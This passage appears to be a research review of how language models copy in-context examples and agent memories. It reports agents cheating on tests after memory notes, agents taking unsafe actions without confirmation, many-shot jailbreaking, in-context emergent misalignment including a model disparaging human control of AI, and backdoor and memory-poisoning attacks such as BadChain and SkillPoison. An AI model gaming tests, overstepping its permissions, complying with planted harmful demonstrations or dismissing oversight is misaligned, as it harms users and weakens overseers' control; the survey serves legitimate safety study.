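When the other examples in the prompt contained irrelevant steps, adding one clean example raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on base-9 sums from 32% to 45%. Zhou and colleagues raised it to 59% by having the model use the clean example to rewrite the cluttered ones, then solve several versions of the prompt and choose the most common answer. Some of that gain probably came from the voting, since voting without rewriting reached 42%. Even so, the results suggest that GPT-3.5 could separate useful steps from useless ones when it had a clean example to compare them with.

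GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less easily distracted. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the questions in worked examples of logic problems and shuffled the given facts. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. But the worked solutions ignored the added facts, so a model that imitated them closely would have learned to leave out irrelevant facts.

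## Tool-using agents that repeat past procedures where they do not apply

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the examples that models copied. Many agents instead collect examples from their own work. When an agent completes a task, software saves the procedure in a skill memory and adds it to the agent's context when a similar task comes up. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing procedures this way can strengthen an agent's preference for the wrong tool.

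In the simplest version, each stored skill consists of a goal, the steps that achieved it and the tools used. For a new task, the system ranks the skills by how closely their text, steps and tools match the task, then adds the top few to the context. A closely matching procedure may still fail on the new task.

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to cancel Thursday's meeting with Dana. The agent looks up the meeting and cancels it with a tool named delete_event. Later the user asks it to cancel Friday's meeting with Omar, and the agent retrieves the procedure it used for Thursday's meeting. But Omar organised the Friday meeting, so the right tool is decline_invitation. The calendar entry lists the organiser, but the stored procedure doesn't include a step to check it.

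### The wrong-tool margin

A language model calculates each token's probability from a score. Lin and colleagues read these scores just as the agent is about to name a tool, and calculate:

wrong-tool margin = best score of a wrong tool − best score of the correct tool or of abstaining

The wrong tools in this formula are ones that resemble the right one, and abstaining means calling no tool. If the wrong tool delete_event scores 9, decline_invitation 6 and abstaining 4, the margin is 9 − 6 = 3. A positive margin means that the model is more likely to call a wrong tool than to choose the best alternative. Each point multiplies those odds by about 2.7, so a margin of 3 makes delete_event about 20 times as likely as decline_invitation.

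Lin and colleagues measured the margin in situations where the retrieved skill looked relevant but did not apply:

| Added to the context | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.31 |
| Two plain skills | 10.71 |
| Two skills padded with irrelevant text | 6.60 |
| Two skills padded with more procedure text | 5.14 |
| Two skills with notes on when they apply | 2.26 |

Two plain skills raised the margin by 47%, which multiplied the odds of choosing the wrong tool by about 30. Lin and colleagues call this the skill imitation trap.

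However, a margin of 7.31 already makes the wrong tool about 1,500 times as likely as the best alternative, so in a typical case the skills may only have reinforced a mistake the model would have made anyway. Lin and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, extended reasoning helped models resist a misleading pattern.

### Notes on when a skill applies

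The remedy is to add notes to each skill on when it applies, what signs suggest a risk, what to avoid and how to recover from a failure. A model writes these notes from successful runs and, where available, failed ones. For the calendar skill, the notes might restrict delete_event to meetings the user organised and recommend declining the invitation if the deletion fails.

With these notes, the margin fell to 2.26, which still makes the wrong tool about ten times as likely as the best alternative. Much of the drop may have come from the longer text, since lengthening the skills by the same amount with more procedure text lowered the margin to 5.14. Both additions brought the margin below the 7.31 measured without any skills, which is hard to explain if procedure text always encourages imitation.

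A further test shows that the content of the notes matters too. Lin and colleagues left the notes in the context but blocked the model's attention to them at the moment it named a tool. In Qwen3-8B, the margin rose by 3.45. Blocking attention to the procedure, or to random text of the same length, had no such effect. Lin and colleagues report that blocking the notes restored 69.4% of the difference between plain skills and skills with notes, but their published margins give a smaller share:

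3.45 ÷ (10.71 − 2.26) = 41%

In the larger Qwen3-14B, the margin rose by only 0.27. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may take in the notes through more routes, so blocking one has less effect.

### Why skill memory can still pay

Plain skill memory improved results on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated apps. The table gives the share of 168 tasks that each model completed:

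| Model | No memory | Plain skills | Skills with conditions of use only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

With plain skills, Qwen3-32B completed only six more tasks, but all four models improved. The full method also includes software that checks the agent's tool calls and helps it recover from errors, so the results in the last column are not due to the notes alone. When Lin and colleagues removed the recovery step for Qwen3-8B, its success rate fell to 29.2%, slightly below its rate without memory.

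On BFCL, a test of function calling, plain skills lowered the scores of the two smaller models and raised those of the two larger ones. Lin and colleagues consider BFCL's questions with a missing function a direct test of the trap, because the agent has to reject similar but unsuitable functions. Yet plain skills raised both larger models' scores on those questions, from 45.5% to 49.0% and from 50.0% to 53.0%. On questions with missing information, plain skills lowered the largest model's score from 44.5% to 40.0%.

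A memory can raise average success while making some tasks much harder:

average change = share of tasks that fit × gain − share that do not fit × loss

Suppose the retrieved skill fits 90% of tasks and raises success on them by 8 percentage points, but lowers success on the remaining 10% by 30 points. The average change is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30 = +4.2 points. A developer who looked only at the average would keep the memory and miss the 30-point drop.

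*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) found that the same memory systems can both help agents and mislead them. In simulated household tasks, one memory system raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 52% to 76%. But on tasks designed to mislead it, the share of the model's reasoning that relied on one type of misleading association rose from 11% to 40%. For example, an agent might go to the microwave because one appears in its retrieved memories, even when the current task doesn't require it.

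### Agents that follow their past runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't show copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

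The driving agent performed better at first under every storage policy when it received the same retrieved examples with the stored outputs corrected. This is better evidence that errors in its memory had been making it worse. Its success rate was 41% with a fixed memory of correct examples. The rate fell to 32% when the agent stored every run, including bad ones, and rose to 51% when it stored only runs that passed a strict check against the correct answer.

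Deleting a bad rule from memory may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule can shape an agent's next run and the agent can then derive the same rule again from the record of that run. Of the memory designs they compared, the one with the highest overall success rate kept the records but wrote new guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards. Simply storing past runs still beat having no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

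Repeating a past procedure can severely hurt performance when two tasks look alike but require opposite actions. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated science laboratory. On one group of tasks, an agent framework with its own memory scored −100, while an agent without memory solved them. According to Zhu and colleagues, the first agent had retrieved a procedure for an opposite goal and followed it step by step. In their own system, they linked skills with opposite actions, such as heating and cooling, and warned the agent not to confuse them. This raised the average laboratory score from 78.7 to 96.7, though the benchmark has only 23 tasks. On web tasks, which involve few such opposites, the gain was 1.8 points.

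Agents can also keep acting on a fact that is no longer true. In a game described in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the horizontal controls reverse between certain levels. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 5 started a level assuming the old controls still worked after they had reversed. In one run, it corrected the mistake, then applied the correction to the next level, where the controls had reversed again. Trying the previous level's controls first is reasonable, but after one reversal the agent had reason to check them.

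Newer models make such mistakes in more consequential settings. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct software that they could not edit and an outdated test that it failed. The right repair was to update the test. After ten such repairs, the agents attempted tasks where the tests contradicted the specification, so passing them required cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% of runs with the notes it had written during the repairs. Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. Because the study included a control without memory, it is strong evidence that a legitimate procedure can cause misconduct on other tasks, even when no one has planted a malicious memory.

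In another experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the original instruction. On later tasks with much higher stakes, the notes raised Sonnet's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to between 66% and 81%, depending on the type of task. This began with an instruction, so it isn't strictly imitation, but it shows how an agent can leave out the conditions on a procedure when summarising it.

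The full transcripts of these chores usually had less effect than the notes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Removing or replacing full records of past runs hurt performance on most tasks, while corrupting short summaries or replacing them with meaningless symbols usually made little difference. One likely reason for the difference is that many of those summaries were vague, whereas the notes about confirmation were plain commands. Zhao and colleagues also mainly measured task success, which may not reveal changes in the steps an agent takes.

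### Redundant steps

The studies of past runs above mostly concern mistaken copying, and there is less evidence that agents copy pointless steps.

In the closest study, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the same tasks with a particular skill, a similar skill or no skill. They identified 182 cases in which both the run with the skill under study and the comparison run succeeded, but the skill more than doubled either the time or the tokens used without reducing the other. In 114 of these, the main cause was unnecessary work, including 67 cases of excessive testing or checking.

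These skills were written instructions, often with checklists, so the agents did much of the extra work out of obedience rather than imitation. An agent also can't always know in advance that a check will find nothing. Dong and colleagues selected these cases for their high cost, so the figures don't show how often skills cause wasted work.

The same study suggests that agents seldom fail by using a skill outside its scope. Dong and colleagues put only 2 of 125 failures in that category, possibly because the agent could choose whether to load each skill. More often, the skill was relevant but the agent got a detail wrong or left it out. In one case, the task required four kinds of setting to be adjustable. The skill's example covered only three, and the agent copied it and omitted the fourth.

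*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose memory contained a procedure for paging through search results, with no clear rule for when to stop. Deleting the procedure led the agent to take fewer steps on average and make more successful purchases. The extra paging had therefore wasted steps and prevented some purchases.

Neither study counted how often agents repeated a specific useless action from a past run. To measure this, researchers could insert a harmless redundant step, such as listing a folder's contents twice, into stored runs and count how often the agent takes that step with and without those runs in its context.

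## Demonstrations of harmful behaviour

Attackers can try to bypass a model's safety training by filling the context with invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that harmful answers become more likely as the number of these exchanges grows, and that the trend is regular enough to predict how many an attack needs.

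That finding leaves open whether the model learns from the examples that the assistant in this conversation does whatever anyone asks, or more specifically that it answers harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing harmful demonstrations, which pair a harmful request with a helpful answer, and benign ones, which pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. They then gave the model a new harmful request and recorded whether it refused.

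### Which examples count

The study compares three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What raises harmful compliance | Effect of adding benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | Any example of a helpful answer | The same as adding harmful examples |
| Harmful count | Harmful examples only | None |
| Joint count | Both kinds matter, but differently | A rise (amplification) or a fall (dilution) |

Dai and Patel tested four models with downloadable weights on 1,404 harmful requests, using two random selections of examples for each. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and any other reply counted as compliance, even if it was useless. With no examples in the context, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% of the requests, Gemma-4-31B with 22%, OLMo-3.1-32B with 16% and GPT-OSS-20B with 10%.

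They first kept the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples, and the differences were significant at every total. These three models therefore distinguish between the two kinds of example rather than responding only to the total number.

The result for GPT-OSS is less certain because its compliance stayed low whatever the examples were, which makes it hard to tell which kind it tends to follow. The share of harmful examples had a significant effect at some total numbers of examples, but at none when the benign examples were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests.

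### What benign examples do

Next, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They fitted the results with this formula:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(benign examples + 1)

A negative β₂ means that benign examples make the model refuse more often. For Gemma, β₂ was −0.201. If the logarithm is natural, which is usual but which the paper doesn't state, 31 benign examples change the log-odds by:

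−0.201 × ln(32) = −0.201 × 3.466 ≈ −0.70

Since e^(−0.70) is about 0.50, the odds of compliance halve. A request that Gemma would have answered half the time would now get an answer a third of the time. With logarithms to base 10, the odds would fall by only about a quarter. The same calculation with natural logarithms gives these results for all four models:

| Model | β₂ | Change in the odds from 31 benign examples |
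|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Llama and Gemma therefore fit the joint-count hypothesis with dilution, and OLMo fits the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS shows slight amplification. A 12% increase in the odds would raise its compliance from 10% to about 11%.

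Because of the logarithm, each additional benign example also has less effect. Halving Gemma's odds a second time would take 1,023 benign examples in total, if the formula held that far.

In one condition, Llama saw 16 harmful examples and 48 benign ones, and it complied with harmful requests about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples.

The benign examples were general requests, mostly unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer from them that the assistant is helpful and harmless, and then refuse as such an assistant would. In the evidence-accumulation formula, each benign example would count slightly against harmful compliance. A simpler possibility is that longer contexts weaken the effect of the harmful examples. The benign examples came first in this test, so they did not push the harmful ones further from the final request. But the study did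 not test the same amount of unrelated text, which would show whether length alone matters.

### Training and order

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when benign examples stopped affecting it. When the model had been trained only on sample conversations, benign examples made it more likely to answer harmful requests (β₂ = +0.092). By the calculation above, 31 of them would raise the odds of its answering by more than a third. The model apparently extended the helpfulness shown in the examples to any request.

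The effect disappeared after the next stage, training on preferred answers. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance further without changing the effect of benign examples. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, OLMo 3.1 32B also became better during preference training at following an instruction when a pattern contradicted it. Both results come from one family of models, and they don't show whether the training method or the particular answers caused the changes.

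The order of the examples affected compliance in every model except GPT-OSS. With 32 harmful and 32 benign examples, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the final request. It was lowest when benign examples came last, and putting the harmful ones at the beginning or in the middle then made little difference. Compliance was higher with the harmful examples last than with them first, by 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

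With 16 harmful examples among 64, Gemma complied 51% of the time when the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other orders. It complied 22% of the time without any examples, so harmful examples elsewhere in the list had little effect. Jiao and colleagues also found that the position of a false example affected how much damage it did, so a formula that only counts examples leaves out the effect of their order.

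### Copying a prefix while refusing

Harmful compliance isn't strictly overimitation, but Dai and Patel also ran a test that resembles a child copying a useless tap. They began every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!", and checked whether the model used it too. Half of the 64 examples were harmful.

When Llama was given examples that began with "Answer:", it began 86.9% of its refusals with that word. A refusal doesn't need the word, and the researchers compared the results with a condition without examples. The user may want every reply to begin with "Answer:", but is less likely to want a refusal to begin with "Sure I can help with that!", which contradicts it. When the examples began with that sentence, Llama still began 51.5% of its refusals with it.

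By contrast, Gemma used "Sure I can help with that!" in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals, and it rarely copied "Answer:". OLMo was between the two, copying the friendly phrase in 15% to 18% of refusals across different mixtures of examples. GPT-OSS mostly gave a standard refusal without either phrase.

How often a model copies a useless phrase is therefore a poor predictor of how often it copies harmful behaviour. With 16 harmful examples among 64, Llama copied "Answer:" almost as often as it could, but its harmful compliance was lower than with no examples. Across the mixtures tested, Gemma's harmful compliance rose by 34 to 42 percentage points, although it copied "Answer:" in fewer than 3% of its replies. If a single tendency to continue patterns explained both kinds of copying, the model that copied the phrase more often should also have copied the harmful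 behaviour more often.

However, the two kinds of copying are not completely independent. Adding "Sure I can help with that!" to the start of the examples raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious, or may not have matched how it normally writes a compliant answer.

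They also conclude that Gemma's refusals override the format it learned from the examples, whereas Llama handles format and compliance separately. The results for Gemma could partly have another cause. The phrase comes first in a reply, and a model that has just written "Sure I can help with that!" may be less likely to refuse afterwards. Inserting the phrase at the start of Gemma's replies and letting it continue would show how often it still refuses.

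### Harmful answers to harmless questions

In the experiments above, the final request resembled the harmful examples. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful examples on one subject also affect answers to innocent questions on others. Researchers first observed this effect, called emergent misalignment, when models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give dangerous or hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

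Afonin and colleagues put 16 examples in the prompt, all from one subject (medicine, finance or extreme sports). In each, a user asked an innocent question and received reckless advice. The model then answered an open-ended question on a different subject, drawn from a set of 48. In a second version, the examples contained common misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories, and the researchers had removed answers that could do direct harm.

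GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rates for nine of the models were:

| Model | After reckless advice | After false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
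| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper summarises the rate of misaligned answers as 1% to 24%, but some models stayed at zero, and the highest rate came from examples that were false rather than harmful. The examples caused nearly all of the misalignment, since without them the only misaligned answer was a borderline reply by Gemini 3 Pro about keeping a neighbour off a lawn.

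Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that percentages from this widely used method are sensitive to the small set of questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Two researchers from the in-context study checked 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro by hand and found that GPT-4o, the judge, had missed over a third of the misaligned ones and wrongly flagged at most one. The study's rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

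The effect weakened quickly when some of the examples were true, much as benign examples made Llama and Gemma refuse more often. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers fell from 24.2% when all 16 statements were false to 7.9% when a quarter were true, and to 1.6% when half were. The model gave some misaligned answers after only two false statements.

### Larger models and reasoning

Afonin and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible. In their nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the larger model had the higher rate in five and the lower rate in one. In the other three, the rates were too close to tell which was higher.

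This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the five comparisons are between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and these show a substantial difference. In the other three, Qwen3 Max had a rate of about 1% and a smaller Qwen model had 0%. The researchers counted a difference when the two confidence intervals did not overlap, but their method gives a rate of zero an interval with no width, so almost any rate above zero would count as higher. The results suggest that making models larger doesn't prevent the problem, but rates differ more between developers than between sizes.

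Reasoning before answering didn't help either. It raised the rate from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast, although neither difference was clearly significant. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, by contrast, reasoning made models much better at resisting a misleading pattern. One likely reason is that those models had an explicit instruction to follow, whereas here only the examples indicated how the user wanted the question answered.

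The written reasoning supports this, as 67% of the traces that led to misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, so the models often recognised the problem. One user with no training planned to go scuba diving alone and asked what could go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "Providing safety warnings would break the pattern" and replied that nothing bad would happen. In another run of the same question, it reasoned that safety came first and listed the ways a diver can die.

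Afonin and colleagues explain the misalignment as a conflict between being safe and following the context. To test this, they added a short instruction to the start of the prompt, telling the model to prioritise one or the other. The examples were the 16 false statements:

| Model | No instruction | Prioritise safety | Prioritise the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
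| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking also fell to zero with the safety instruction, and rose to 15.1% with the instruction to follow the context. Two words about safety thus removed most of the effect in three of the four models. This suggests that the models knew which answer was safe but were unsure which kind the user wanted. The result would be hard to explain if the examples had changed what the models regarded as harmful. Grok 4 fits this explanation less well, because telling it to follow the context made no difference.

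### From copying to inferring a character

An induction head that matches exact tokens can copy "Answer:", but it can't produce misaligned advice on a subject the examples never mention. To do that, the model has to pick up something more general. This could be a simple rule, such as "give a false answer" or "recommend the reckless option". It could also be a character, meaning an idea of who would have written all the examples and what else they would say.

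A simple rule inferred from the examples can explain some of the answers. After two examples that stated common misconceptions, one model told a user with a hangover to drink more alcohol, which is another common misconception. After examples of bad medical advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether humans should always control AI systems. It called human control an outdated belief and argued that AI systems make better decisions. A rule about giving bad medical advice doesn't explain that answer, but a model playing a character who is contemptuous of caution, or an AI villain from fiction, might give it.

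The type of falsehood also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time after 16 conspiracy theories, but 3.1% of the time after 16 logical errors, such as denying that all positive numbers are positive. Both sets were false, so learning to answer falsely doesn't explain the difference. Conspiracy theories may be stronger evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy. Afonin and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary, partly because the categories overlap.

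Examples of insecure code had no such effect on the Gemini and Qwen models tested. However, when a user asked Qwen3 Max for help with a hangover, it replied with the beginning of a web program. The reply showed no hostility, so this is another case of a model copying the form of its examples without copying harmful behaviour.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether reading harmful text is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers, identically worded, either as the assistant's replies in earlier exchanges or as excerpts from documents. With financial advice, 30.6% of the model's later answers were misaligned after the demonstrations and 0.6% after the documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on questions unrelated to money, danger, health or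 crime.

The question-and-answer layout alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. When Liu and colleagues labelled the same exchanges as negative examples, the rate of misaligned answers was zero. When they presented the answers as documents but told the model to continue in the same style, the rate rose to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents produced no misaligned answers. Gemini therefore has to treat the harmful text as behaviour to continue for the effect to occur. The 68% is unsurprising because the model was following instructions, but the roughly 30% after plain demonstrations is informative because nobody had asked the model to be reckless.

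In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned character. The description produced misaligned answers 69% of the time for finance and 42% for sports, compared with 41% and 23% for the examples. Examples can thus have a similar, though weaker, effect to a character description. This supports the idea that the model infers a character from the examples, but a model that follows instructions could treat either the examples or the description as a request to play a part.

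The source of the examples also affected some models. When Liu and colleagues told Grok 4.1 to continue the pattern in its own earlier replies, 35% of its answers were misaligned with financial examples and 19% with sports examples. When the same text came from a tool, the rates were 2% or lower. Gemini followed both sources about equally. A tendency to stay consistent with its own replies could therefore explain some of Grok's behaviour but little of Gemini's.

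GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test with about 32 answers per condition. A test of that size could miss a rate of several per cent, but not one as high as Gemini's. Evidently, not all capable language models continue such examples the way Gemini does.

### Historical personas

When a model learns to give reckless advice, it is hard to tell whether it has adopted a character or learned a rule to be reckless, because both would produce many of the same answers. Facts about someone's life make a clearer test, because a person's birthplace and habits are connected to their opinions only by belonging to the same person.

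Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with 15 personas. Ten were historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Llama 3.3 70B read up to 32 questions and answers in which the persona described their life in the first person without being explicitly named. It then answered questions about its own name, birthplace, era and occupation, and another model judged whether it was speaking as the persona:

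| Facts in the context | Answers given as the persona |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 32 | 50% |

The model also began to answer open-ended questions, such as those about the nature of truth, in character. Its average score rose from 5 without facts to 30 with 32 facts, on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (a fully convincing persona).

Individual figures varied widely around these averages, with the model answering as some of the more famous ones 80% to 100% of the time and never as some of the obscure ones. If it were only copying the style of first-person answers, fame should make little difference. The facts seem to identify someone the model learned about in training, and it then fills in the rest. This is good evidence that examples can make a model adopt a whole character, although it doesn't show that reckless advice works the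 same way.

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether the model comes to treat the persona's beliefs as true. They trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They applied it to statements the persona would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, which Darwin presumably believed.

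The examples changed what the model said much more than how it represented these statements. The probe rated falsehoods that the persona would have believed slightly higher than other falsehoods, but still much closer to false statements than to true ones. The examples often failed to produce the persona, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because a direct instruction to play the persona worked every time and also left the model's representation of truth largely unchanged.

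Fine-tuning on harmful data had a deeper effect. Sturgeon and colleagues used it to make a version of Llama 3.3 70B misaligned. In that version, falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 28% of the distance from false towards true on the probe's scale, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged. A version fine-tuned to speak as a historical persona defended its false claims only 14% of the time, and its representation of the persona's false beliefs moved just 5% of the distance.

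These results suggest that a model that infers a character from examples is closer to playing a role than to changing its beliefs. Gemini's reasoning about the diver fits this, since it recognised the danger before denying it. But the probe study measured misalignment only after fine-tuning, so nobody has yet checked directly whether reckless examples in the context change a model's representation of truth. A truth probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, not only to whether the model treats it as true.

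Even after fine-tuning, a misaligned model's behaviour doesn't always match how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

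## Backdoors and prompt injection through planted demonstrations

An attacker can exploit a language model's tendency to copy by planting examples where the model will read them. Some create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Others are part of a prompt injection, in which text in a web page, a tool result or other material diverts the model from its user's task.

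What an attacker needs depends on where the example sits:

| Where the example sits | Who must be able to write there | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Someone who supplies the prompt or intercepts it | No |
| Agent's memory or skill store | Someone who influences what the agent reads or which runs it learns from | No |
| Web page or tool result | Anyone who can publish text that the agent will read | No |
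| Training data | Someone who contributes to the data | Yes |

A planted example works if the model copies it, even if the model would not obey a planted command. A defence that trains the model to ignore strangers' commands might therefore not stop it from copying what strangers appear to have done.

### An extra step in worked examples

The closest parallel to a child's useless tap is in *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which gave four models worked examples of arithmetic, common-sense and letter problems. Some examples included a trigger in the question and an extra step in the solution. In arithmetic, the extra step multiplied the correct result by a fixed number.

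When a new question contained the trigger, GPT-4 reproduced the extra step and changed its answer in 97.0% of cases on average. The averages for the other three models ranged from 76.6% to 87.1%. Without the trigger, most models were nearly as accurate as before, so a user who tested the prompt on ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

The attack depended on the written-out step. When the examples contained the trigger and the altered answer but no extra step, its success rate never exceeded 18.3%. Simpler tasks don't need such a step. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack by Shuai Zhao and colleagues (2024), who tampered with examples in the prompt so that a trigger produced an answer the attacker chose.

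The extra multiplication isn't strictly overimitation, because it changes the result. GPT-4 may also have treated it as a rule. When the researchers asked it to interpret the trigger, it usually explained that the phrase called for an additional operation, which is a reasonable inference from examples where the two always appear together.

Another test fits this explanation less well. On school maths problems, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 10% or less when the researchers moved the trigger phrase to a different place in the question. A model that had learned what the phrase meant should have responded to it anywhere. But position made little difference on three of the six tasks, so GPT-4 may have learned a rule in some cases and copied surface patterns in the examples in others.

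Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to attack. GPT-4 fits this conclusion, since it was both the most accurate model and the easiest to attack. PaLM2 does not, since it was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but slightly easier to attack. Four models from 2023 are too few to establish a trend.

The attacker has to control the prompt, for instance by selling ready-made prompts or intercepting the user's text. Deleting the examples removes the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues instead shuffled the steps within each example, the attack's success rate on school maths fell from 97.0% to 37.7%, but the model's normal accuracy also fell, from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words cut the success rate to 0.4% and accuracy to 53.5%.

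On the two common-sense tasks, shuffling the words cut the attack's success from over 99% to 5.3% and 0.7%, while accuracy fell by only about four points. Shuffling therefore seems a reasonable defence where the model gains little from following the worked steps, although the paper describes both defences as ineffective.

### Planted successes in an agent's memory

An agent usually writes its own memory, so an attacker can corrupt that memory just by influencing what the agent reads or does. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels for such attacks and reports that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit.

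Srivastava and He built a memory with 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones, which presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as past successes. For 12 typical data-analysis requests, the memory returned 48 records, of which 23 were planted. Random selection would have returned about four planted ones. The experiment did not measure how often the agent copied a shortcut. The attack relies on imitation only once the planted records are in memory. To get them there, it assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a document.

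*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did afterwards. The attacker chooses which of the agent's real successful runs the system learns from, and attaches notes crediting a step that was right in those tasks but is wrong in others. In the calendar example above, this would be like training the assistant only on meetings the user had organised, until it learned to delete any meeting.

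The researchers tested two systems that turn past runs into skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, with 15 chosen runs each. "Rule used" is the share of later tasks in which the agent applied the targeted step:

| Task and system | Rule used, no attack | Rule used, after attack | Fall in accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, AutoSkill | 75.0% | 91.0% | 70.0 points | 73.7% |
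| Sentence inference, Trace2Skill | 82.0% | 91.0% | 79.0 points | 71.1% |
| Paraphrases, AutoSkill | 3.3% | 44.3% | 22.4 points | 17.9% |
| Paraphrases, Trace2Skill | 98.6% | 99.5% | 74.8 points | 95.7% |
| Code, AutoSkill | 19.0% | 32.1% | 9.5 points | 30.6% |
| Code, Trace2Skill | 25.0% | 51.2% | 17.6 points | 36.6% |

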